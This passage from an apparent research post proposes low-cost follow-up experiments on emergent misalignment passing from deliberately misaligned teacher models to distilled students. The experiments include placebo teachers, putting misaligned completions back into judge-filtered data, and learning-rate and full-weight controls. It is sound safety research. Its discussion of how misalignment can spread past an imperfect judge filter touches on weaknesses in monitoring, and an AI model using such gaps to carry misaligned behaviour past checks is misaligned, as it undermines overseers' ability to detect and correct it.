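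### What could be done cheaply?

Plotting the judge's pass rate over time from the logs of the existing filtered runs might show whether misaligned answers became common on the training prompts. The filtering comparison covers three student models. The main experiments used 12 teachers for each model, and if the filtering comparison did the same, there are already 36 pairs of filtered and unfiltered students. Publishing the difference for each pair would show how consistent the result is.

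Subtracting the kept average, training on rejected completions and adding a bonus all require only small changes to the reward code. The frozen experiment needs little compute because the sampling and the teacher's scoring can both take place before training starts, as *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* points out for its own variant. The cross-base experiment could reuse models from Askin and colleagues, who made misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-14B for their work on emergent misalignment and trained Qwen3-14B students for their distillation work. Varying the starting rates would take the most compute if every student needs its own teacher, though fine-tuning one misaligned model took them only 20 to 75 minutes on a single GPU.

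Almost all of these designs would be stronger with a placebo teacher, fine-tuned on the same prompts for the same number of steps but with good answers instead of bad ones. The dataset already includes an aligned answer to every prompt. Any misalignment in this teacher's students would come from the distillation procedure.

One of several remaining confounds is that the judge will miss some misaligned completions, and even a few misses could produce the same result as the shared-weights route. To check this, researchers could put a known number of misaligned completions back into the filtered data and measure how quickly the EM rate changes. If adding 20 per pass makes no difference, a few misses can't explain the result.

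Misalignment on new prompts also depends on both how much the student changed on its training prompts and how far that change spread. Measuring both would separate these two effects.

Low-rank adapters may favour the shared-weights route, so the key comparison should include some students with all their weights trained. A high learning rate can bring every group to the same plateau before the first measurement. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* also finds that the learning rate largely determines how much a student forgets, which could include its safety training. Running each comparison at a low and a high learning rate, with early measurements at both, would show whether a lack of difference between groups comes from measuring them after they reached the same plateau.
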